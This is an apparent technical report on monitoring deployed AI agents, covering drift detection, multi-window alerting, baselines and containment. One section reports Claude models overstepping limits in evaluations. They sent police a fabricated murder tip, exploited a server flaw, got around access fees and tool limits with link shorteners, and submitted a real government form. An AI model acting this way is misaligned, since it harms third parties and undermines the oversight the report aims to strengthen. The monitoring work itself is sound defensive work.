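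The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, every hour for more than four months. The endpoints belonged to ten providers and returned over 1.7 million responses. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if S, calculated for two neighbouring periods of 24 samples, exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

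No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and at least one of the changes was probably superficial. The strict alarm rule may also have missed small changes. The study is good evidence that endpoints change without notice, but it doesn't show how often these changes affect users.

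Log-probabilities are also often unavailable. When the researchers tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of those that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes an alternative that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At the lowest temperature setting, a tiny change in the model can switch which of the two it outputs. To find border inputs, the researchers send random inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. For most of the 131 endpoints they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes about as well as log-probability tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that relies only on answers.

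These probes help detect a change in the model, but a different reply to "x" doesn't mean that the support agent has started to pay bad refunds. The operator therefore also needs test cases that resemble the agent's work. Ordinary cases are inefficient, since 500 of them would produce only about two bad refunds. If the operator instead used 500 borderline cases, in which the agent makes a mistake 20% of the time, each run would produce about 100 mistakes, give or take about 9 by chance. A rise in the error rate to 26% would add 30 mistakes, which is a clear difference as long as the baseline averages many earlier runs.

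The operator has to run these cases with simulated tools and fixed return policies. Otherwise, a legitimate policy change would look like drift. The operator also can't convert the error rate on borderline cases directly into a live error rate, because an agent could get worse at borderline cases while improving on ordinary ones. Probes can therefore supplement the live count but not replace it.

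### Drift over long use and from memory

Many discussions assume that long-running agents slowly get worse, as an agent can within a single long session. The best-known numbers come from simulations rather than agents in use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. The paper covers 847 simulated workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, apparently over 3 to 18 months. The correct answers, the human interventions and the passage of time were also simulated.

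These figures therefore depend on the assumptions Rath built into the simulation. The paper's low p-values show that chance is unlikely to explain the differences within that simulation, but they are not evidence about real agents. The claim that three countermeasures together reduce drift by 81.5% has the same limitation.

Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures such as the similarity of answers, the choice of tools and the rate of human intervention. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The 12 measures are more useful as separate charts, because the index can hide a serious change in one of them. For example, the stability of tool arguments, which for the support agent include the refund amount, has a weight of only about 8%. If that measure fell to zero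 while the others stayed normal, the index would drop from about 0.94 to 0.86 and raise no alarm.

Research on memory often uses "drift" to mean something else. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, define memory drift as an adversarial or misleading memory that changes what an agent does. Their method has these steps:

1. Stop a recorded session just before an action and list the memories that the agent retrieved.
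2. Have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts.
3. Continue the session twice from the same point, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or rescued the task.
5. Repeat this for the other memories, and use the results to train a small model that predicts a memory's risk without any replays.

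The comparison is good evidence of cause and effect because the two continuations differ in only one memory. However, the researchers used benchmarks of deliberate attacks, so their results don't show how quickly an agent's behaviour changes as ordinary notes accumulate. Testing memories one at a time can also miss notes that are harmless separately but misleading together.

Evidence from live systems is scarce for monitoring in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from sources outside academic journals and from vendors' claims.

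An operator can measure the effect of memory on its support agent by choosing 5% of shoppers at random, as in a canary release, and having the agent handle their requests without its stored notes. Comparing long-standing shoppers with new ones would be misleading, because the two groups probably ask for different things. If the chosen shoppers account for 5% of sessions, they will have about 30,000 sessions in 12 weeks and, at the usual rate, about 120 bad refunds. That is enough to detect a difference of about 30% in the rate of bad refunds with and without memory.

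## Combining the levels into one alerting system

An operator that monitors sessions, companies and the whole deployment has to choose a window and a threshold for each, and the alerts all go to the same few reviewers. Network administrators faced a smaller version of this problem in the 2000s when trying to detect computer worms.

### Several windows for one measure

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It tries many network addresses to find new machines to infect, so administrators counted how many different addresses each machine contacted within a few seconds and raised an alarm above a set limit. A high limit missed slow worms, while a low one flagged machines that were only briefly busy.

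*A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment* (Sekar, Xie and colleagues, 2006) proposed using several time windows at once, each with its own limit. Normal machines make contacts in short bursts and mostly return to addresses they already know, so their count of different addresses grows more and more slowly as the window gets longer, whereas a worm keeps adding new addresses at a steady rate. The researchers confirmed this pattern in a week of traffic from 1,133 machines in a university department.

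To catch every worm that contacts at least r new addresses per second, a window of w seconds needs a limit of r × w. The slowest worms in the study contacted 0.1 addresses per second. In a 20-second window, the limit would have to be two addresses, which normal machines often exceed. In a 500-second window it would be 50, which they rarely reach. But a fast worm can do a lot of damage in 500 seconds. For each worm speed, the simpler version of the method therefore picks the window that minimises

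r × w + β × F(r, w),

where r × w is the number of addresses the worm reaches during the window, F is the false-alarm rate at that limit, and β is the weight the administrator gives to false alarms. An alarm in any window counts, and the software merges alarms from one machine that occur close together.

Sekar and colleagues used two later days of traffic to compare the combined method with single windows whose limits were low enough to catch the same worms. On one of those days, a 20-second window raised an average of 3.37 alarms every 10 seconds, a 200-second window raised 0.17, and the combined method raised 0.04. The combined method therefore raised about 14 alarms an hour, compared with about 1,200 for the 20-second window. Much of the improvement came from the longer windows, and the short ones were included mainly to detect worms faster. The researchers couldn't check which alarms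 were real, because the recordings left out the traffic's contents and disguised the addresses.

### Counting the records an agent opens

For the support agent, the closest equivalent is the number of different shoppers whose records it opens. This number should level off quickly within a session, because the agent opens the record of the shopper it is talking to, perhaps another for a gift recipient, and then returns to the same ones. An agent copying the database keeps opening new ones. The operator could allow three records in any one minute and five in a whole session. An agent that opened a new record every two minutes would stay within the first limit but break the second after ten minutes.

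The analogy fails across sessions because almost every session brings a new shopper, so a company's 250 weekly sessions involve nearly 250 records, and 1,000 sessions involve nearly 1,000. The operator should therefore count only the records that don't belong to the shopper in the session. Suppose a company normally has five of these a week, and an attacker obtains one more each day. After one day the expected count is 1.7 instead of 0.7, which nobody would notice. After four weeks it is 48 instead of 20, a difference more than six times the usual chance variation. The longer window helps only because chance variation grows more slowly than the total.

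The analogy also fails because a worm has to contact many machines to spread, while an agent can do serious harm with a single record, for example by giving a woman's new address to a violent former partner. No single count will catch most of an agent's faults the way a count of addresses catches most worms.

The response to an alarm transfers better to AI agents. Sekar and colleagues let a flagged machine keep using addresses it had already contacted since the alarm, but limited how many new ones it could add until somebody examined it. With this limit, a simulated worm that tried one address every two seconds infected 10% of the vulnerable machines in 1,000 seconds, compared with about 60% when the only response was for administrators to investigate and then isolate infected machines. Similarly, a flagged support agent could finish serving the current shopper while the software blocked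 its access to all other records.

### Alerts based on an error budget

Engineers who run large online services also combine windows. Their method, which Google's handbook on site reliability made popular, starts with an objective, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The burn rate, as Datadog explains, is the error rate divided by this budget. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up its budget exactly at the end of the period, and at 2 it does so in half the time. The share of the budget that a fault uses during one window is

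budget consumed = burn rate × window / period.

According to yair_stark (2022), Google's scheme raises an alert if a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour, 5% in six hours or 10% in 72 hours. With a 30-day period, the one-hour alert has a burn rate of 14.4. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes pairing each long window with one a twelfth as long and alerting only when both exceed the threshold. The short window ends the alert soon after the fault ends. Without it, a severe five-minute failure could keep the one-hour alert active for most of an hour.

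The support agent's operator could set its objective at the limit it chose before release, a bad-refund rate of 0.50%. Over 28 days and 200,000 sessions, that is a budget of 1,000 bad refunds, of which normal operation uses 800. The thresholds are then:

| Long window | Short window | Budget consumed | Burn rate | Bad refunds that raise an alert | Normal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 13.4 | 20 | 1.2 |
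| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 5.6 | 50 | 7 |
| 72 hours | 6 hours | 10% | 0.93 | 100 | 86 |

*How to alert on SLOs*, a tutorial on these objectives, gives a formula for the delay:

time to alert = (error budget / error rate) × window × burn rate.

If a broken release caused bad refunds in 10% of sessions, the one-hour alert would fire after (0.005 / 0.10) × 60 × 13.4 minutes, or about 40 minutes. An alert with a long window can fire before the full window has passed.

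The 72-hour threshold is too low for this agent. Chance alone would raise the count from its normal 86 to 100 or more in about one window in 15, so the operator should raise the threshold to about 114, which is three standard deviations above normal. The original threshold depends only on how much harm the operator will tolerate, not on how much the normal count varies.

However, a budget can reveal a fault that has been in the baseline from the start. An agent that had always issued bad refunds in 0.80% of sessions would use up the 28-day budget in less than 18 days.

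Burn rates don't work for a single company. Its 28-day budget is only five bad refunds, so a single one uses up 20% and exceeds all three long-window thresholds. At this scale it is better to count bad refunds directly, still with several windows:

| Window for one company | Alert at | False alarms across all 200 companies | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 bad refunds | 0.6 a week | A rate of 20%, usually on the first day |
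| One week | 5 bad refunds | 0.7 a week | A rate of 4%, nearly always in the first full week |
| 12 weeks | 23 bad refunds | 0.6 every 12 weeks | A rate of 0.8%, about 60% of the time |

As with worm detection, longer windows can catch slower faults. The daily limit corresponds to 21 bad refunds a week, and the 12-week limit to about two a week. These false-alarm figures assume all companies normally have the same rate, so the limits should be somewhat higher for companies whose rate is usually above average.

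### Four faults at every level

The table uses four faults in the support agent to show what each level contributes. The operator compares one week of 50,000 sessions with a baseline of 800 bad refunds in 200,000 sessions. The standard error of the difference between the two bad-refund rates is 0.032 percentage points, or about 16 bad refunds a week. The table assumes that the operator labels every session correctly and counts each session with bad refunds once.

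| Fault | In one session | At one company in a week | Whole deployment in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One session issues 40 refunds | 40 refunds instead of none or one | 2 bad sessions instead of 1 | 201 instead of 200: 0.1 standard errors |
| (b) One company's rate rises to 4% | An ordinary bad refund | 10 instead of 1 | 209 instead of 200: 0.6 standard errors |
| (c) An update raises every company's rate to 0.52% | An ordinary bad refund | 1.3 instead of 1 | 260 instead of 200: 3.8 standard errors |
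| (d) The rate rises by 2% of itself every week | An ordinary bad refund | 1.02 instead of 1 | 204, up from 200 the week before: 0.2 standard errors |

A limit of three refunds per session would stop fault (a) at the fourth payment. The weekly counts don't show it because the whole session counts only once. If the operator also counted individual refunds, it would see the company's total rise from about 50 to 90, but by then the agent would have paid out the money.

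Checks of single sessions can find all ten of the bad refunds in fault (b), but they list them alongside 199 from other companies. None of the ten shows that somebody has deleted the line about the 30-day limit. Waiting doesn't help much, because after four weeks the deployment's total is 836 instead of 800, a rise of only 0.9 standard errors. To detect the deletion, the operator has to look at the company's own count.

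Fault (c) causes more than six times as many extra bad refunds as fault (b), but no company could tell 1.3 a week from 1. The figure of 3.8 standard errors is a best case because it leaves out ordinary week-to-week changes in the true rate, so the operator may need several weeks to be sure.

Comparison with the recent past does not reveal fault (d). Even against the average of the previous four weeks, the count is only about 5% higher, or 0.6 standard errors. Against the original baseline, the expected count passes three standard errors in week 11, when it reaches 249, and a CUSUM would typically raise an alarm around week 8. By week 11 the agent will have issued about 280 extra bad refunds. After a year it would be issuing 560 a week. The operator therefore needs a fixed baseline as well as a rolling one.

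A single fault can also set off alerts at several levels. If a release raised the rate to 4% everywhere, the operator would see 2,000 bad refunds in a week, alerts for nearly all 200 companies and one for the deployment. Reviewers should receive these as one case. A simple way to group them is to find the narrowest scope that explains the excess. In fault (b), leaving out the affected company reduces the total to 199 bad refunds at 199 companies, which is exactly normal, so reviewers should start with that company. In fault (c), leaving out any one company makes almost no difference, so they should start with the update.

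### Dividing the reviewers' time

The levels differ in how soon they reveal a fault and how much work they create:

| Level | Delay | Cost | Smallest visible fault | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Seconds to hours | Checking all 50,000 sessions, with mostly false alerts | One clearly abnormal session | Faults that make ordinary mistakes more common |
| One company | A day to 12 weeks | About 2,000 comparisons a week | A tenfold rise in a week, or a doubling in 12 weeks | Small changes that affect every company |
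| Whole deployment, one week | About a week | Few comparisons, but long investigations | A rise of about 24% | Faults at one company, and gradual change |
| Whole deployment, 12 weeks against a fixed baseline | Up to 12 weeks | Keeping labels comparable for months | A rise of about 12% | Faults that were already in the baseline |
| Several agents together | Minutes to weeks | Linking traces from different systems | A harmful chain of normal steps | Faults inside a single agent |

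The figures of 24% and 12% correspond to three standard errors and allow only for chance.

Suppose the operator has one full-time reviewer, or 40 hours a week. It could divide them like this:

| Use of time | Expected number | Time for each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session alerts | 80 a week | 5 minutes | 7 |
| Company alerts | 6 a week | 1 hour | 6 |
| Deployment alerts | 1 every four weeks | 2 days | 4 |
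| Chains across several agents | 4 a week | 1 hour | 4 |
| Randomly chosen sessions | 120 a week | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Reserve for confirmed faults | – | – | 9 |

The 80 session alerts are roughly the number that the two-stage monitor for hijacked sessions produces. The deployment figure is about how many alerts daily and weekly charts of ten measures would produce by chance. The randomly chosen sessions will rarely contain a bad refund, but they can reveal faults that no rule or measure covers, and they show the reviewer what normal sessions look like.

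The operator should set the thresholds to fit the available hours. If session alerts doubled to 160 a week, they would take up most of the reserve, and a busy reviewer would probably start closing them unread. Raising the threshold is better because the operator then knows which cases will go unexamined.

The division should also reflect how much harm an early alert prevents. Fault (b) causes nine extra bad refunds a week at $40 each, or $360 a week. If nobody would otherwise notice for eight weeks, a prompt alert saves about $2,900. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, spending an hour on each company alert would pay for itself even if only one in 50 were real. For the same reason, an alert about a possible data leak should get more time than one about a few wasted tokens, even if the second is more likely to be real.

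### Several agents together

Many businesses use several agents that pass work to one another. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* distinguishes tracing, which reconstructs one request, from monitoring whether many requests have started to depart from a baseline. It recommends baselines for how often agents message each other, how often each workflow runs, how quickly agents respond, and how many errors each pair of agents produces. It also recommends an alert when the pattern of which agents communicate with each other changes. The guidance gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

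A hypothetical retailer has 45 agents that handle orders, refunds and other tasks. Each agent opens about 1,000 customer records a day, give or take 50. A fault in a shared tool then makes every agent open 20 more a day. This increase is less than half of one agent's normal variation, but it adds up to 900 extra records a day across all 45. If the agents vary independently, their daily total normally varies by about 335 (50 × √45), so the excess is 2.7 times the normal variation after one day and 5.4 times after four.

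But the agents probably don't vary independently, because a sale makes all of them busy at once. In the worst case, the total varies by 45 × 50 = 2,250 records, and 900 extra records would be as hard to notice as 20 extra were for one agent. Counting records per customer request instead of per day removes much of this shared variation.

Harm can also come from a chain in which every agent does its job correctly. At the retailer, an account agent might change a customer's email address, a loyalty agent might convert the customer's points into a voucher, and a delivery agent might send the voucher to the new address. Each step is routine, but together they could be a theft. To see the whole chain, the retailer has to attach one identifier to the original request and keep it through every handover. It can also flag the first message between any two agents. The 45 agents form 990 possible pairs,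 most of which will never exchange a message, so these flags are rare enough for a person to review.

Human approval doesn't reliably solve this problem. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that each agent's approval screen may show only that agent's part of the chain. In their example, a request to "schedule follow-up emails" hides five tool calls, one of which queries a database of 50,000 customer records. A generative model proposed the threats in their list and an expert reviewed them, so the example is a plausible risk but not a recorded incident.

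### The false police tip

A recent case shows how long a harmful session can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model claimed in the tip to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

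Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and they didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

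A check of the single session could have caught the tip before it reached the police. The simplest check would have been a rule that stopped the agent before it submitted any form on a real website. A model judge might have missed the problem if it only compared the action with the instructions, which didn't forbid it. A baseline might have missed it too, because submitting forms would have been normal if the agent had done so since testing began. Broader levels of monitoring would have been little use. One tip would have raised any total by only one, and a profile of the sites the agent visited wouldn't have helped because the sites were random. A random sample of 1% of sessions would have had only a 1% chance of including the session.

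Other cases from the same review were better suited to broader monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

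In one evaluation, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form instead. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation. Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Because the expected number of submissions to the real site was zero, even three in 1,000 runs would have stood out in a count across all runs. A count of web addresses across all evaluations could also have revealed that several models used link shorteners.

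The choice of which records to examine also contributed to the delay. ITmedia reports that Anthropic's review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later extended to tests on real websites. In its September assessment of four break-ins by its models, Anthropic says that its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of cybersecurity sessions that did have internet access. As a result, it did not find a January break-in until August.

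Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those in the second. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe. A search this broad can find rare faults that nobody was counting, but only after the harm has occurred.

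Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of its test environments and also needed monitoring that could intervene in real time. Anthropic has since added detection and blocking measures, which in tests blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tests don't show how well the measures would handle a new kind of behaviour. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

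## Investigating alerts and updating the baseline

If an alert shows that the support agent's bad refunds rose from 200 to 260 in a week, the agent may have become worse, the judge may have changed, or there may have been more disputed returns than usual. Li points out that a team may roll back a healthy version if it mistakes a changed judge for a worse product, and leaves a real fault in place if it wrongly blames the judge.

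### From the alert to a decision

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Confirm the data. Check that traces have arrived from all companies, that no field has changed its name, and that the judge still gives the same answers on its labelled sessions.
2. Look for a known cause. Compare the start of the change with the dates of releases and policy changes, and correct the rate for any mix shift.
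3. Read sampled traces. Take 30 bad refunds from the week of the alert and 30 from the baseline period, and shuffle them so that the reader doesn't know which is which. If the 60 extra refunds have a new cause, it should account for about seven of the first 30 and none of the others.
4. Find the narrowest scope that explains the change, such as one company, task type, tool or language.
5. Accept the change, repair the fault, restrict the agent or roll back to the previous version.

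The operator can accept a rise in total refunds if a company has deliberately extended its return period. If somebody has deleted the 30-day limit from one company's instructions, the operator only needs to restore it. When the cause is unclear, the operator can restrict the agent while investigating, for example by passing its refunds to staff. If a fault began with a release and affects everyone, the operator can roll back to the old model if it is still available.

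Sudden improvements need checking too. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US retailer Target uses a model judge to monitor its product recommendations and search results. The system also raises an alert when the average score jumps by two points on a ten-point scale, because a data problem is more likely than a real improvement. If the support agent had no bad refunds for a week, the operator should suspect a fault in the judge or the payment tool.

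The Target system also shows how a narrow scope helps engineers find a fault. In one case, the low scores clustered among rarely viewed products in a few categories, which helped engineers find a calculation error in one step. In another, the system recommended an adult horror paperback to people looking at a children's board book. The bad suggestions came from a secondary source that filled empty places in the list. Engineers compared the old and new methods on 99 products, and the share of low-scoring recommendations fell from 41.6% to 9.8%. They used the same judge to find the problem and score the repair, so people should also read some of the new results.

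Several faults at once are harder to separate. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
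| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Each change affected different sessions at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations did not reproduce the faults. Tracing the bug took over a week, partly because two unrelated experiments obscured it. To find the third fault, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

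An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis. Still, an operator can track the order of tool calls without a judge or a test suite.

Language models can help read traces, but their diagnoses need checking. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type from a single trace in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Also giving the models a fault-free trace of the same task helped with some faults, raising detection of oversized inputs by up to 55 percentage points, but bypassed safeguards remained a problem. The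 other models tested were small, so stronger ones may do better.

### Ranking by severity, frequency and detectability

When several findings are waiting for one reviewer, the operator has to put them in order. Engineers in industries such as aerospace use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which scores each fault for severity, frequency and detectability, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores. A fault that is hard to detect gets a high score because it can do harm for longer. With invented scores, three findings about the support agent might look like this:

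| Finding | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad refunds rise by 2% every week | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |
| The agent occasionally reveals a stranger's address | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| A slow tool makes the agent repeat its calls | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |

Ranking by the product puts the refunds ahead of the addresses, although a revealed address could endanger someone. The operator should therefore investigate every finding with a severity of 9 or 10 first, then use the product to order the rest.

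In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) replace detectability with exposure, meaning how much of the system a fault affects and for how long. They also warn that averages create "false confidence", because common, easy cases can hide failures in rare, difficult ones. For example, if one case in ten is complex, an agent that succeeds in 95% of routine cases and 15% of complex ones succeeds in 87% overall. Their warning is an argument that their experiment did not test.

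Researchers ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on synthetic company documents. The agent had two known defects: it read every document as an invoice, and its step for comparing documents received nothing to compare. Monitors based on rules and statistics produced 10,453 findings, which the researchers ranked by severity alone. They sent the 243 most severe findings to people and left the rest to automatic tracking.

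The ranking cut the number of findings to review by a factor of 43, but this is weak evidence that it works. Of the 243 findings left to review, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had counted by mistake. Of the findings sent to automatic tracking, 10,057 came from the invoice defect, which badly needed repair. An operator should group findings by cause before ranking them, since a single serious defect can produce thousands of minor findings.

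The researchers had also planted an error, such as a wrong total, in the documents for 100 of the runs. The monitors' results for these runs looked the same as for the error-free versions, because the agent's own defects hid any difference. The experiment covers only one agent, but it gives a good reason to repair broken connections between components before looking for subtle mistakes.

### Pausing or isolating the agent

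Investigations often take hours, and the agent may continue to do harm in the meantime. Just over half of the 525 security professionals in Abnormal AI's November 2026 survey said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and fix a behavioural anomaly. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* notes that this includes anomalies unrelated to agents. In Trellix's survey of 600 security chiefs, respondents estimated that detecting an incident involving insiders took about seven hours and responding took another eight. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) adds that 79% said AI made these investigations slower and more complicated. Abnormal AI and Trellix both sell security products and rely on respondents' estimates, so the figures are only a rough guide.

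If a broken release caused bad refunds in 10% of sessions, the support agent would issue about 30 an hour. At $40 each, four hours would cost $4,800. The operator may therefore want to isolate the agent before it knows the cause. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends this order:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and unfinished operations.
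2. Revoke its credentials. If the operator only stops the program, somebody can restart it with the same permissions.
3. Notify the systems that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

AWS also recommends requiring several people to approve the agent's return. Many organisations can't isolate an agent this quickly. In a survey of more than 380 professionals by Salt Security, another vendor, only 17.5% said they could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

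A mistaken pause can be expensive. The support agent handles about 300 sessions an hour. If a person needs six minutes for each session and costs $50 an hour, replacing the agent takes 30 people and costs $1,500 an hour, which is more than the $1,200 an hour lost to the broken release. Passing only the refund cases, a fifth of all sessions, to staff costs $300 an hour and prevents the same loss.

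The operator pays for the staff whether or not the alert is real. If p is the probability that the fault is real, L the hourly loss that the restriction prevents and c its hourly cost, restricting the agent is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

For the broken release, p has to exceed 300 / 1,200, or 25%. An update that adds 60 bad refunds a week loses only about $14 an hour, so the agent can keep running while somebody investigates. Weak evidence is enough to act on when people could be harmed, so an agent that may be revealing addresses should lose access to them.

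Isolation can also interrupt work halfway, for example after the agent has cancelled an order but before it has paid the refund. A rollback can bring back a fault that the newer version had fixed. If there is time, the operator should check for these problems before isolating the agent or rolling it back.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

After an investigation, the operator has to decide which baseline to compare later weeks with. In Abnormal AI's survey, nearly half of respondents said they were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called themselves very or extremely effective. Yet 87% said that baselining of users and systems in general was mostly or fully in operation, according to IT Brew. Research offers limited help, since Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers related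 to validating agents and found only 14 that were mainly about validity over time.

A rolling baseline adjusts to legitimate changes, such as new products or longer return periods. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that if the baseline is frozen at release, every day will eventually be flagged as abnormal. It recommends weekly updates for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less frequent updates for stable agents.

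But a rolling baseline also incorporates faults. AWS explains that in its monitoring service, spikes from the previous 14 days can become part of the expected range. Operators can choose how quickly the baseline adapts, but AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* warns that a real, lasting change is more likely to pass as normal when the baseline adapts faster.

The support agent's slowest fault, in which bad refunds rise by 2% every week, shows how much this matters. The table compares each week's expected count with the average of the previous four weeks and with a fixed baseline of 200 a week from 200,000 sessions:

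| Week | Expected bad refunds | Excess over the rolling baseline | Excess over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 216 | 0.6 standard errors | 1.0 standard errors |
| 8 | 234 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 249 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 26 | 335 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| 52 | 560 | 1.0 | 23 |

As before, the fixed baseline reveals the fault in about week 11, when the excess reaches three standard errors. Against the rolling baseline, the expected excess would take about three years to reach that limit, and by then the agent would be issuing more than 4,000 bad refunds a week. An unusually high week might trigger an alert earlier, but the next week would probably look normal again. These figures allow only for chance variation. If the underlying rate also varies by 15% from week to week, the fixed baseline doesn't reveal the fault until about week 23.

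A longer rolling baseline makes gradual changes easier to detect but can still miss them. Nesen and colleagues compare each run with the previous seven days to find sudden changes, and compare the seven-day average with the 30-day average to find gradual ones. If a metric rose steadily by 2% a week, the seven-day average would stay only about 3% above the 30-day average. They chose their thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured detection delays or false alerts.

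The operator should therefore keep both kinds of baseline. The main drawback is having to explain the same legitimate change more than once. If four such changes a year set off the fixed comparison and each takes two days to investigate, the operator spends eight working days a year on them. When the judge changes, the old and new judges should both label the same week of sessions so that the fixed baseline stays comparable. At the price Li gives for a strong judge, about $0.0016 for 600 tokens of input, relabelling 50,000 sessions costs about $80, or up to $800 if the traces are ten times as long. This is cheap for a business that would otherwise pay out hundreds of extra bad refunds, but the operator has to keep those conversations until the comparison is finished.

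### When to measure afresh

A fixed baseline should change only for a reason that the operator can write down:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New model | All task types, and the alert thresholds |
| New instructions | The tasks they affect, and a sample of the others |
| New tool | The tasks that use it, and the monitor's false-alarm rate |
| New customer group | That group, separately at first |

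Alarm thresholds need checking for each model because a rule that works for one can fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarm rules that researchers developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected drift in only 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold rule detected drift in 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

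A new baseline needs as many sessions as the original, so it may take weeks to collect. Until it is ready, the operator can keep comparing the new version with the old baseline and checking individual sessions.

Even if a new baseline is close to the last one, it must also meet the limit set before the first release. If every release raises the rate of bad refunds by 5%, each step looks small, but after five releases the rate has gone from 0.40% to 0.51%, above the original limit of 0.50%. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for agents with a similar safeguard. When users' feedback leads to a new set of reference examples, the software tests both the old and the new set before adopting the change.

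### Keeping known faults out

After finding a fault, the operator should remove the affected sessions from the baseline data, or the whole period if it can't identify those sessions. AWS's *Using CloudWatch outlier detection* describes a setting that excludes chosen periods, such as deployments, from the software's training data. But a rolling baseline keeps updating during the investigation, before anyone knows which sessions to remove.

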